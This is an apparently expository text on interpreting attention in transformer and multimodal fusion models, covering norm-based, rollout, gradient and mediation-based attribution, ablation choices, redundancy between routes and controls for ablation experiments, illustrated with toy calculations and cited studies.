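A source's vector $u_j$ can be long and still contribute little to the answer, because the contribution $w \cdot u_j$ also depends on the angle between $w$ and $u_j$. The contribution is zero when the two vectors are at right angles and negative when $u_j$ points away from the answer. The norm of $u_j$ is never negative, so it cannot indicate a negative contribution.

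In the example, let $w$ have length 1. Suppose A's projected value vector has a component of 0.5 along $w$ and 3 at right angles to it, while B's has length 4 and points along $w$. A's vector has length 3.04, so the weighted norms are 2.43 for A and 0.80 for B. Norm-based analysis still rates A about three times as high as B, although A contributes half as much to the score. A does change the position's vector more than B does, but it might, for example, supply the layout of the street, which is irrelevant to whether the bus is red.

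Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine size with direction in what they call an influence score. They applied it to the attention heads of a text classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a language model. For head $h$ of layer $k$, the score is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h} \, C_{k,h} \, \lambda_k .$$

Here, $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the dot product of the head's output with the difference between the output directions for "injection" and "benign", so its sign shows which class the head favours. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\lambda_k$ is the layer's share across all layers.

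Multiplying by these shares seems questionable because $\Delta_{k,h}$ already includes the length of the head's output. The score therefore counts size more than once, and its terms no longer add up to the classifier's output. In the A and B example, the dot products of 0.4 and 0.8 sum to the 1.2 that attention adds. Multiplying them by shares of one third and two thirds gives 0.13 and 0.53, which do not sum to 1.2.

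The score may still be useful for ranking heads. Bouger and colleagues tested this by removing heads, using 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. Removing the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks reduced detections by 257, compared with 161 when they selected heads by direction alone and 117 by size alone. For benign prompts, the combined score barely helped. Removing its six heads reduced correct classifications by 9, compared with 8 for size alone, while selecting by direction alone increased them by 47. Even the 257 lost detections are less than 3% of the attacks, and Bouger and colleagues attribute this small effect to redundancy in the network. They did not compare the results with removing six heads at random.

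The influence score also ranks heads rather than sources, so it does not show whether a head that pushes the answer strongly towards "red" is drawing on the photograph or the question.

### A component shared by a whole modality

Sources can also have value vectors that are nearly the same. All the patches of an image might carry a common component that identifies them as image tokens or describes the general scene. Let $m$ be the mean projected value vector of the tokens in a modality $G$, and let $\tilde{u}_j = u_j - m$ be what distinguishes token $j$. For one head,

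$$\sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij} u_j = m \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij} + \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij} \tilde{u}_j .$$

The first term depends only on the total weight on the modality, not on how the head distributes it among the tokens. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.7 and adds 2.0 to the score per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and adds 2.1 per unit. Together they add 1.61. If the two patches exchanged weights, they would add 1.67, so the score would hardly change even though a heatmap would look very different.

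Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, draws the same distinction by comparing attention with Bayesian statistics. Imagine that one source holds the information the query needs, and read the attention weight as the probability that it is source $j$. Softmax weights equal the Bayesian posterior exactly under two assumptions. The queries for source $j$ must follow a Gaussian distribution centred on its key, with variance $\sqrt{d}$ in each dimension, which gives the log-likelihood

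$$\log p(q_i \mid j) = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{\lVert k_j \rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d}} + \text{const}.$$

The prior probability of source $j$ must also be proportional to $\exp(\lVert k_j \rVert^2 / 2\sqrt{d})$. The prior then cancels the second term and leaves the usual attention score.

Even under these assumptions, the weight measures how well the evidence supports a source, not how much the source influences the prediction. In Chedid's example, two hypotheses have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and they give the next word probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. The combined prediction is 0.6995, and giving all the weight to the unlikely hypothesis would lower it by less than 0.01. Conversely, if the likely hypothesis gives a word zero probability and the unlikely one gives it 0.8, the combined probability is 0.04, all of it from the hypothesis with 5% of the weight. The argument is purely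 mathematical, and the distinction between support and influence holds whether or not trained models meet the Gaussian assumptions, which is an open question.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe VTRACE, a method for vision-language models that corrects for shared components by replacing each $u_j$ with $\tilde{u}_j$ before scoring the token. This makes sense for ranking patches against each other, but it discards too much for comparing the image with the text, because $m$ times the image's attention mass may be a large part of what the image adds. However, some of $m$ would be the same for any photograph, and the weights cannot be used to separate that part from what this photograph supplies.

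### Bypasses and learned gates

In the A and B example, the bypass adds more to the score than either source. How to credit the bypass depends on what $x_i$ contains. If $x_i$ carries content from A, A's total is 1.4, more than B's 0.8. In a cross-attention model whose queries come from the text, the bypass carries part of the question's contribution. Some fusion models add further bypasses, such as the linear branch in BioSync, a sensor model discussed later.

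A learned gate controls how much the attention output adds to the bypass. The standard case is Flamingo, which inserts new cross-attention layers into a frozen language model, meaning one whose own parameters stay fixed during training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes how each inserted layer scales the visual input by the hyperbolic tangent of a learned number $g$:

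$$x_i' = x_i + \tanh(g) \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} u_j^{(h)} .$$

The gate is zero when training begins, so the image has no effect on the output, even though the cross-attention weights on the image already sum to 100% at every text position that has an image to attend to. *Flamingo* (2022), which introduced the model, plots the gates of a version with 24 language-model layers. The gates' absolute values grew quickly from zero at all the plotted depths. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the plot, because the vectors entering the gate may also differ in scale between layers.

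With a gate value of 0.1, A and B would add 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 1 from the bypass. A gate scales all the sources in its layer equally, so it doesn't change their ranking there, but it does affect comparisons between the image and the text, and between layers. Averaging attention mass over layers counts a layer with a nearly closed gate as much as one with an open gate.

### Context mixing across layers

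Suppose that mixing in earlier layers has left the vector at an image position with 30% image content and 70% question content. If the answer position then places 0.8 of its weight there and 0.2 on an unmixed question token, the image's share is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. (A later section reports measurements of such mixing in speech models.)

In Flamingo, an image can influence the answer even when the answer's tokens give it a cross-attention weight of exactly zero. Each text token can cross-attend only to the most recent image before it, but the text tokens that attended to earlier images carry that information forward through the language model's self-attention.

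Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace weights back to the input. Attention rollout averages the weights of each layer $l$ over heads to get a matrix $A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)} \tilde{A}^{(l-1)} .$$

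Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the position of interest. For a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, rollout gives the product, 0.1, while flow gives the smaller weight, 0.2.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the correct answer's probability with the attention scores. In the last layer, the mean rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights in the first layer, which precede any mixing, reached 0.69. The lower correlation for raw weights in the last layer supports the mixing explanation, but rollout and flow were hardly better than the first-layer weights alone.

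The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients on 100 sentences and found last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They also warn that rollout and flow favour early tokens in models that process their input from left to right, unless one adjusts for how many positions can attend to each token. This bias would favour the image in a fusion model that places its image tokens first.

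Neither rollout nor flow uses the value vectors, and the factor of one half is an assumption. Rollout would give a cross-attention layer the same influence as its residual connection even if the layer's gate were closed. Flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object that rollout cannot tell evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer score $s$ with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over heads:

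$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \Big( \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h \Big)^{+} .$$

In the A and B example, the gradients are 0.5 and 4, so the products are 0.4 and 0.8, which equal the contributions. The gradient includes the length and direction of the value vector and any gate on the way to the answer.

To trace these products back through two streams, Chefer and colleagues keep a relevance matrix for each pair of modalities. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text position depends on each text token, and $R^{ti}$ how much it depends on each image token. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start at zero. When the text attends to itself, the update is

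$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A} R^{ti} .$$

When the text attends to the image, it is

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A} \bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{it} .$$

The last rule matters most for fusion models. If an image position already contains information from the question, attention to that position also credits the question. The bars on $\bar{R}$ mark a normalisation that gives each token's own content the same total as everything mixed into it. This normalisation is a convention, like rollout's factor of one half, and any comparison of the total relevance of image and text depends partly on it.

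*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer et al., 2020) presents an earlier method that also removes negative contributions but covers only self-attention. Removing them makes a heatmap for "red" easier to read, but it gives a patch that pushes the model strongly toward "blue" the same score as a patch with no effect.

VTRACE extends the tracing to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Information can then pass from a patch to one generated word and from there to later words. Yuan and colleagues score each direct link by how closely the sender's $\tilde{u}_j$, multiplied by its attention weight, aligns with the receiver's whole attention update. They keep only positive values and average over layers. With the scaled links in a matrix $\hat{W}$, they add up the paths of every length:

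$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{W})^{-1} - I .$$

The series has finitely many terms because links only run forward in the text. In one example, an officer's cap was crucial evidence for the answer. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct links, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd when all paths were counted.

VTRACE then rescales the image scores. It masks the image, the text, and both together, measures how much each masking lowers the probability of the original response, and divides the joint effect between the two modalities using Shapley values, which a later section defines. This last step is an intervention, but it sets only the total for each modality and does not change how tokens rank within it.

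Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE's combined ranking of image and text tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, with six sets of visual reasoning questions. They blurred image regions or blanked question tokens in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original response. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly as tokens are removed, which gives a low deletion score, and rises quickly as they are restored, which gives a high insertion score. Averaged over the six sets, VTRACE scored 0.61 for insertion and 0.18 for deletion, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for attention rollout.

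Most of the improvement came from following indirect paths. In an ablation test, removing them lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing mean subtraction lowered it only to 0.599 and removing rescaling only to 0.602. Context mixing therefore seems to have caused much more error in this model than shared components did. Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the ranking of the tokens, so they cannot confirm that a token with twice the score contributes twice as much.

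### Nonlinear layers after attention

The score in the A and B example can be split into a contribution from each source because it is a weighted sum. In a real transformer, further networks process the vector after attention, and they may ignore or amplify a change in it, or combine the sources. Chedid's example is a layer that squares its input. Two sources with values of −1 and 1 and equal weights average to zero, so the layer outputs zero, although either source alone would produce a nonzero output. Squaring the values before averaging them would give 1.

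In the A and B example, squaring the part of the score that passes through attention gives 1.2² = 1.44. Of this, 0.16 comes from A alone, 0.64 from B alone, and 0.64 from the interaction between them. Multiplying weights by gradients assigns 0.96 to A and 1.92 to B. This correctly ranks B above A, but the credits sum to 2.88, twice the output, because a gradient measures only the slope at the current input.

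### Why a corrected weight is not an intervention

The table lists the causes of divergence that each measure addresses in the form described above.

| Measure | Corrects for | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based analysis | Vector length | Direction, shared components, bypasses, gates, context mixing, nonlinear layers |
| Rollout and flow | Context mixing; residual connections at a fixed one half | Length, direction, shared components, gates, nonlinear layers |
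| Gradient-weighted relevance | Length, direction, gates, context mixing; nonlinear layers for small changes | Shared components, negative contributions, the actual size of bypasses |
| VTRACE | Length, shared components, context mixing | Direction relative to the answer, negative contributions, nonlinear layers |
| Influence score | Length and direction, for whole heads | Which source a head used, shared components, context mixing, nonlinear layers |

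A measure that corrected for all seven causes would still describe only a single run of the model on the original input. The rescaling step in VTRACE is the exception. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, distinguishes attribution from the causal effect of altering an input. Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

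A's contribution of 0.4 is measured against a reference in which A's value vector is zero and both attention weights keep their original values. There may be no photograph that produces this combination. Replacing the red bus with a blue one would change the patch's value and also its key, which would change the weights. Deleting B would also change A's contribution, because A would then receive all the weight.

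## Effects of removing an input or blocking a route

To find out what a source contributes, a researcher has to change something and rerun the model. The researcher can change the source itself, for instance by replacing a red bus in a photograph with a blue one. They can also block an attention connection that carries the photograph's content, without changing the photograph, or alter only the attention weights. These interventions are easy to confuse, but their effects can differ in size and even in sign.

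### Changing the source, the route or the weight

The score of "red" in the A and B model from the previous section is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.2, where the three terms come from the bypass, source A and source B. Suppose B is the patch that shows the red bus, and a blue bus in its place would add only 1 per unit of weight instead of 4. Suppose also that the blue bus's different key would raise B's weight to 0.5, leaving 0.5 for A.

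Replacing the bus then gives a score of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, a drop of 0.45. Blocking the connection to B sends all the weight to A and gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a drop of 0.7. Keeping the red bus but setting both weights to 0.5 gives 1 + 0.25 + 2 = 3.25, a rise of 1.05. Only the drop of 0.45 describes how the model responds to a different photograph. The drop of 0.7 measures how much the score depends on one connection while the red bus is still in the picture. The rise of 1.05 measures the effect of changing the weights alone, as Jain and Wallace did when they shuffled weights over fixed hidden states.

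Let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, such as the score of "red" for input $x$. The ablation effect of source $j$ is

$$\Delta_j(r) = f(x) - f(x_{j \leftarrow r}),$$

where $r$ is whatever takes the source's place. The route effect of a set $S$ of attention connections is

$$\rho_S = f(x) - f(x;\, S \text{ blocked}),$$

with every source still in the input. A connection here means one query position drawing on one source in one head of one layer. Both effects are positive if the source or route supported the output. Altering only the weights from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$ has the effect $f(x; \alpha) - f(x; \alpha')$. Blocking is an extreme case of this, because it sets some of the weights to zero.

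Bypasses and context mixing can make the ablation effect and the route effect very different. If the bypass also carries content from A, removing A everywhere lowers the score by 1.4 (with the weights held fixed), while removing only what A sends through attention lowers it by 0.4. In a deeper model, blocking every connection from the answer position to the image could have no effect even if the model used the photograph, because the question tokens had already picked up the colour of the bus.

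### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, divides the effect of a treatment among the paths through which it acts. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches may affect the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2, a language model, as mediators in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

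In one example, the prompt was "The nurse said that", and the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she" was 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. Changing the word while holding a head or neuron at its value for "nurse" measures a direct effect. Keeping "nurse" in the prompt while giving the head or neuron its value for "man" measures an indirect effect.

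Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, set out how these quantities fit together. Let $a$ be the original input, $a'$ the changed one, and $M(a)$ the state of the mediator under $a$. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output when the model runs on $a$ with the mediator set to its state under $a'$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a') \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
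\text{pure indirect effect} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\text{pure direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') .
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect of swapping the bus is its ablation effect with the blue bus as the replacement. The natural indirect effect is a route effect in which the researcher fills the connection with what it would have carried for the blue bus, instead of cutting it. The pure direct effect is what the swap does through every other path. (Terminology varies here. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used the name for what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.)

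The natural indirect effect and the pure direct effect always add up to the total effect. If the pure indirect effect is used instead, the sum can differ from the total by the interaction between the mediator and the paths around it. Two small models show why this matters. In both, the photograph reaches the answer through an attention connection and a bypass, the output is 1 for "red" and 0 otherwise, and the changed input is a blank picture. Either path is enough to produce "red" in the first model, while both are necessary in the second, perhaps because one carries the location of the bus and the other carries the colours.

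| Quantity | Either path is enough | Both paths are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (remove the connection's content) | 0 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (add it to the blank-picture run) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

Removing the connection's content has no effect when either path is enough, and restoring only that content has no effect when both paths are necessary. Someone who runs only one of these tests could therefore wrongly conclude that the connection does nothing.

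Interactions of this kind are common in language models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each indirect effect and compared the two rankings. On a task where the changed prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. The changed prompt differed more from the original on a task about which of two named people received something, and the correlation there was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

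They also proved a bound on the interaction. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the mediator, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that the rest of the network applies to both, then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert .$$

The last factor measures how curved $\Psi$ is and is zero when $\Psi$ is linear. The bound explains why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single word, found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. It is also a reason to replace the picture with one of a blue bus rather than a blank one. But a picture of a blue bus tests only the effect of colour, so a model that used the original picture to recognise that there was a bus would seem to use it less than it does.

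### Replacements for a removed source

Standard ways to remove an input are to replace it with zero, the dataset mean or a value from another example, or to mask it. In the A and B model, these methods give the following scores and drops from 2.2.

| Replacement | A: score | A: drop | B: score | B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero value vector, weights kept | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Dataset mean (0.5 for A, 3 for B) | 2.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
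| Another example (1 for A, 2 for B) | 2.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Mask, softmax renormalised | 5.0 | −2.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Zeroing the value vectors recovers the contributions from the previous section, 0.4 and 0.8. It measures what the source adds compared with passing on nothing, but zero may not act as "nothing" in the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can be unusual enough to act as a strong signal. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing components did more damage than replacing them with their means, and the researchers had to keep more of the model to preserve its performance.

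Replacing a source with its dataset mean measures what this particular photograph adds compared with a typical one. A's drop is zero because its content is average, not because the model doesn't use it. If A always added 0.5, its drop would be zero for every photograph, because mean replacement removes only what distinguishes a source and keeps the component that all photographs share. When nearly all buses in the dataset are red, the average bus patch may still support "red".

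A value from another example avoids the blurred average, which may resemble no real input. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) draws the replacement $z_i$ for feature $i$ at random and averages the change in the model's loss $\ell$, its error relative to the correct answer $y$:

$$\Delta \ell = \ell\big(f(x_1, \dots, z_i, \dots, x_n),\, y\big) - \ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) .$$

A source's effect on the loss is different from its effect on the output, because a source that pushes the model towards a wrong answer has a large effect on the output but negative importance for accuracy. Replacing the source with its values from random examples and averaging the results gives the same drop as mean replacement if the output is linear in the source, but the two can differ if it is not. Suppose B's value per unit of weight is 2 in half of the examples and 4 in the rest, and a later layer squares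 the 1.2 that attention adds. Mean replacement then lowers the result from 1.44 to 1.00, while random replacement lowers it to 1.04 on average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists these choices and proposes another, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes as the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible.

Masking sets a source's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow to sum to one. If $\bar{u}$ is the weighted average of what all the sources add per unit of weight (1.2 in the example) and $u_j$ is the amount for source $j$, then

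$$\rho_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j} \, (u_j - \bar{u}) .$$

For A this gives 4 × (0.5 − 1.2) = −2.8, and for B it gives 0.25 × (4 − 1.2) = 0.7. Masking thus compares a source with the average of everything the head draws on. A adds to the score, but masking it raises the score to 5 because its weight goes to B, which adds eight times as much per unit. The fraction in front also grows quickly with the weight. Under uniform attention over 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, masking the image would multiply every text token's weight by 12.5. (A later section covers how vision-language models redistribute attention.)

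Masking cannot remove a whole image from cross-attention when the softmax covers only image patches. If every score is set to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and if every score is set to the same very low number, it returns uniform weights. Setting the layer's attention output to zero does block the route.

### Masking connections within and between modalities

In *IsoNet*, Tvacke, Patel and colleagues (2025) used masking to measure how much a fusion model depends on exchange between its modalities. IsoNet classifies hand gestures from surface electromyography (sEMG, the electrical activity of muscles) and accelerometer readings. Each channel becomes a token, and five transformer layers process the tokens of both modalities together. The researchers masked either all connections between tokens within each modality or all those between modalities. The table shows the accuracy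 on 17 gestures, which was 91.4% with nothing masked.

| Layers masked | Within modalities | Between modalities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 63.7% | 80.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| All five | 28.6% | 63.6% |

Blocking all exchange between modalities lowers accuracy to 63.6%, which is 30.4% below the baseline in relative terms. This shows that the model depends on cross-modal attention, but not that 30.4% of the predictive signal flows through it, as Tvacke and colleagues conclude. Drops in accuracy do not add up as shares of a signal would. Masking within-modality connections one layer at a time gives drops that sum to 78.8 percentage points, whereas masking them in all layers at once gives a drop of 62.8 points.

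Renormalisation also complicates the comparison. A muscle token that can no longer attend to other muscle tokens places all its weight on accelerometer tokens, so the mask removes some information and amplifies the rest. The two masks probably also differ in size. The dataset has 12 muscle channels and 36 accelerometer channels, so if each channel is a token, 62.5% of the possible pairs fall within a modality.

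Tvacke and colleagues explain the zero effect in layer 5 by proposing that this final layer only refines features the model can already separate. The architecture suggests a simpler explanation, because IsoNet computes its prediction from an extra summary token that belongs to neither modality. If the masks spared the summary token's own connections, they could change only the other tokens in layer 5, which the model does not use afterwards.

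In a separate test, the same researchers removed whole modalities from a related model, the Hierarchical Transformer, by setting their inputs to zero. They also trained versions of it on only one modality from the start.

| Dataset and available input | Other input set to zero | Trained on this input alone |
|---|---|---|
| NinaPro, accelerometer | 51.1% | 97.2% |
| NinaPro, sEMG | 8.9% | 69.9% |
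| HD-sEMG, force sensors | 27.6% | 95.1% |
| HD-sEMG, sEMG | 30.3% | 96.8% |

With both inputs, the model reached about 96% to 98% on NinaPro and 96% to 97% on HD-sEMG. Someone deciding whether to drop the muscle sensors from the NinaPro device would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns. Removing them from the trained fusion model costs about 45 points, while a model trained without them loses less than one. The ablation effect describes what this trained model depends on, not what information the task requires. (A later section reports removal effects for BioSync, another sensor model.)

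On HD-sEMG, zeroing one input lowers accuracy by 68.5 points and zeroing the other lowers it by 65.8. Together, these drops exceed the model's accuracy with both inputs, which is 96.1%. Each modality contains enough information to classify nearly every gesture, but the fusion model learned to combine them and was presumably never trained on an input of zeros. The drops may therefore reflect both dependence on the missing modality and errors caused by an unfamiliar input, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

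### Concentrated attention and ablation effects

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested whether heads that concentrate their attention on one or two sources matter more than heads that spread it evenly. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts values in a table from labelled example rows, and one of its attention mechanisms runs over groups of columns. These groups are sources in the same sense as image patches, though the model has only one modality.

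The researchers measured concentration by normalised entropy, which for attention weights $\alpha_k$ over $F$ sources is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log F} \sum_{k=1}^{F} \alpha_k \log \alpha_k ,$$

averaged over queries and examples. It is 0 if one source receives all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. For tables that follow the rule $y = a \cdot b + c$, two of the three heads in the first layer had an entropy of 0.22. Removing one of them, head 2, changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model. Removing the other, head 0, had almost no effect.

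Gupta and colleagues infer that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but give some reason to doubt that it is necessary. On a second set of tables, with 50 columns, head 1's attention was broad at every layer they report (entropy of at least 0.63). Yet removing it in layer 17 changed the prediction by 0.035 standard deviations, more than removing head 0 in any layer. These results come from two synthetic datasets. Entropy measures only how concentrated the weights are, so two heads with the same entropy may attend to different columns.

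Here too, removal and restoration gave different results. Removing head 2 had the largest effect in the first layer, but restoring its original activation during a run on altered data had the largest effect in layer 6 (counting from 0).

### Redundancy between routes

Removing an input or blocking a route can have no effect because the model has another way to get the same information. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found several such cases in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. They showed the model a strip of six panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside each heart. The model listed those letters from left to right, separated by commas.

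At each comma, the model has to determine which panel the last letter came from to move on to the next heart. One route runs through the token of the letter just written, which has already attended to its panel. The other runs directly from the image to the comma. The researchers blocked attention to the image from the letter's token, from the comma, or from both, and counted how often the next letter stayed the same. It stayed the same in 91.4% of cases when they blocked only the letter's token, 98.6% when they blocked only the comma, and 18.2% when they blocked both.

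Blocking each route separately has effects of 8.6 and 1.4 percentage points, but blocking both has an effect of 81.8. Someone who tested each route alone would conclude that the model hardly needs the image after writing a letter. The remaining 71.8 points appear only when both routes are blocked. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call such a difference a cross-component interaction and prove that measurements of single effects miss it, however precise they are.

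The same pattern appeared when the researchers used four panels and asked for one letter, such as the one inside the star. The model identifies the panel with the star while processing the word "star" and later needs this location at the final position before the answer. It also needs to read the letter.

| Information | Final position blocked | Tokens in between blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
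| Which panel to read | 99.7% | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| Which letter the panel holds | 88.2% | 96.4% | 2.6% |

The table gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct. In the top row, the researchers blocked attention to the word "star". In the bottom row, they blocked attention to the image, but at the final position only for 32 "gaze heads", which normally retrieve the letter. When they blocked every head there, 98.5% of answers stayed correct, more than with the 32 heads alone. Perhaps the remaining heads had supplied misleading information. Blocking more connections does not always make more answers wrong, so a search that removes heads one by one until the answer changes may give a misleading result.

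Gandikota and colleagues also replaced the content that the gaze heads receive instead of blocking it. With weights $\alpha_s$ held fixed, they changed a head's output $o$ to

$$o + \sum_{s} \alpha_s \, (v_s^{\text{new}} - v_s),$$

where the new value vectors came from a picture with different letters. The model then gave the letter from the other picture in 93.7% of cases. The same heads seem dispensable if a researcher blocks them and decisive if a researcher feeds them different content. When they supply nothing, the model relies on the letter that earlier tokens have read. When they supply a wrong letter, it overrides the backup.

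Blocking one route makes it possible to measure how strongly another can affect the answer. In the list task, the researchers replaced the values that the comma receives from the previous letter's token. While the comma could also attend to the image, this moved the next answer in only 17.0% of cases. After they blocked the comma's attention to the image, except through the gaze heads, the same replacement moved the answer in 99.0% of cases. The first figure measures the route's effect in normal operation, and the second measures its ability to determine the answer when the image route is mostly blocked.

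Redundancy between sources can hide dependence in the same way. If a photograph shows a red bus and its caption mentions it, removing either one may change little, but removing both would reveal the dependence. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, average over such combinations. Testing every combination is feasible for three modalities, which allow seven ways to remove one or more, but not for 626 tokens, which have 195,625 pairs alone.

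### Compensation by later components

Removing a component can cause later components to change their behaviour, unlike redundancy, where both routes already operate in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of this self-repair in language models, separates a component's direct effect, which passes straight to the output, from its total effect, which includes all later changes. If removing component B directly lowers the output by 0.8 but a later layer adds back 0.5, the total effect is 0.3. The total effect correctly predicts the output after the removal, but it understates what B supplied in the original run.

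The best-known example is a group of "backup" heads in GPT-2 that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy a name into the answer. Removing one backup head alone has little effect, and researchers found these heads only by removing combinations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that removing all 144 heads harmed performance on the naming task less than removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Some of the other heads must therefore make the correct answer less likely once the circuit is gone.

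*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) observes that standard tests of faithfulness assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. When this assumption fails, the importance of the image depends on whether the text, the bypass and the later layers are free to respond. Holding the later components at their original values gives the direct effect, while letting them adjust gives the total effect, so a report of an ablation has to specify which effect was measured.

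### Controls for ablation experiments

Even a well-defined ablation can be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for removing attention heads from GPT-2 and found that it zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output instead of a head. The output matrix has already mixed the heads together by that point, so each slice contains a little of every head. Huang compared the program with a corrected version that zeroes a head before the mixing. On a task that required the model to copy a word from a repeated sequence, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. The correlation was 0.001 on DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

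This error is easy to miss because the faulty program also changes the output and produces a plausible ranking. Huang recommends an automatic check that the intervention zeroes the chosen head and leaves the others unchanged. For a fusion model, the equivalent is to confirm that an image mask covers every image token and no text token, and that the attention weights on the masked tokens are zero.

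The choice of which output to measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 answered 0.0% of the audit's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly, so ablating a head could make the right word much less likely without changing the model's first choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. Gandikota and colleagues' figures of over 90% are the percentages of answers that stayed the same, so blocking one route may have weakened the model's preference for the right letter more than those figures suggest.

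Removing almost anything may also harm a model somewhat. Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Their average effect on the second half was 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability), compared with 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of each kind matched the selected heads. Testing on new examples matters because the heads with the largest effects in one sample may rank highly partly by chance.

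The matching control for an image would be to remove the same number of random tokens from the same layers. Gandikota and colleagues ran the equivalent control for attention heads. When they blocked the heads that carry the panel's location from the word "star" to the final position, 7.8% of answers stayed the same, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads from the same layers.

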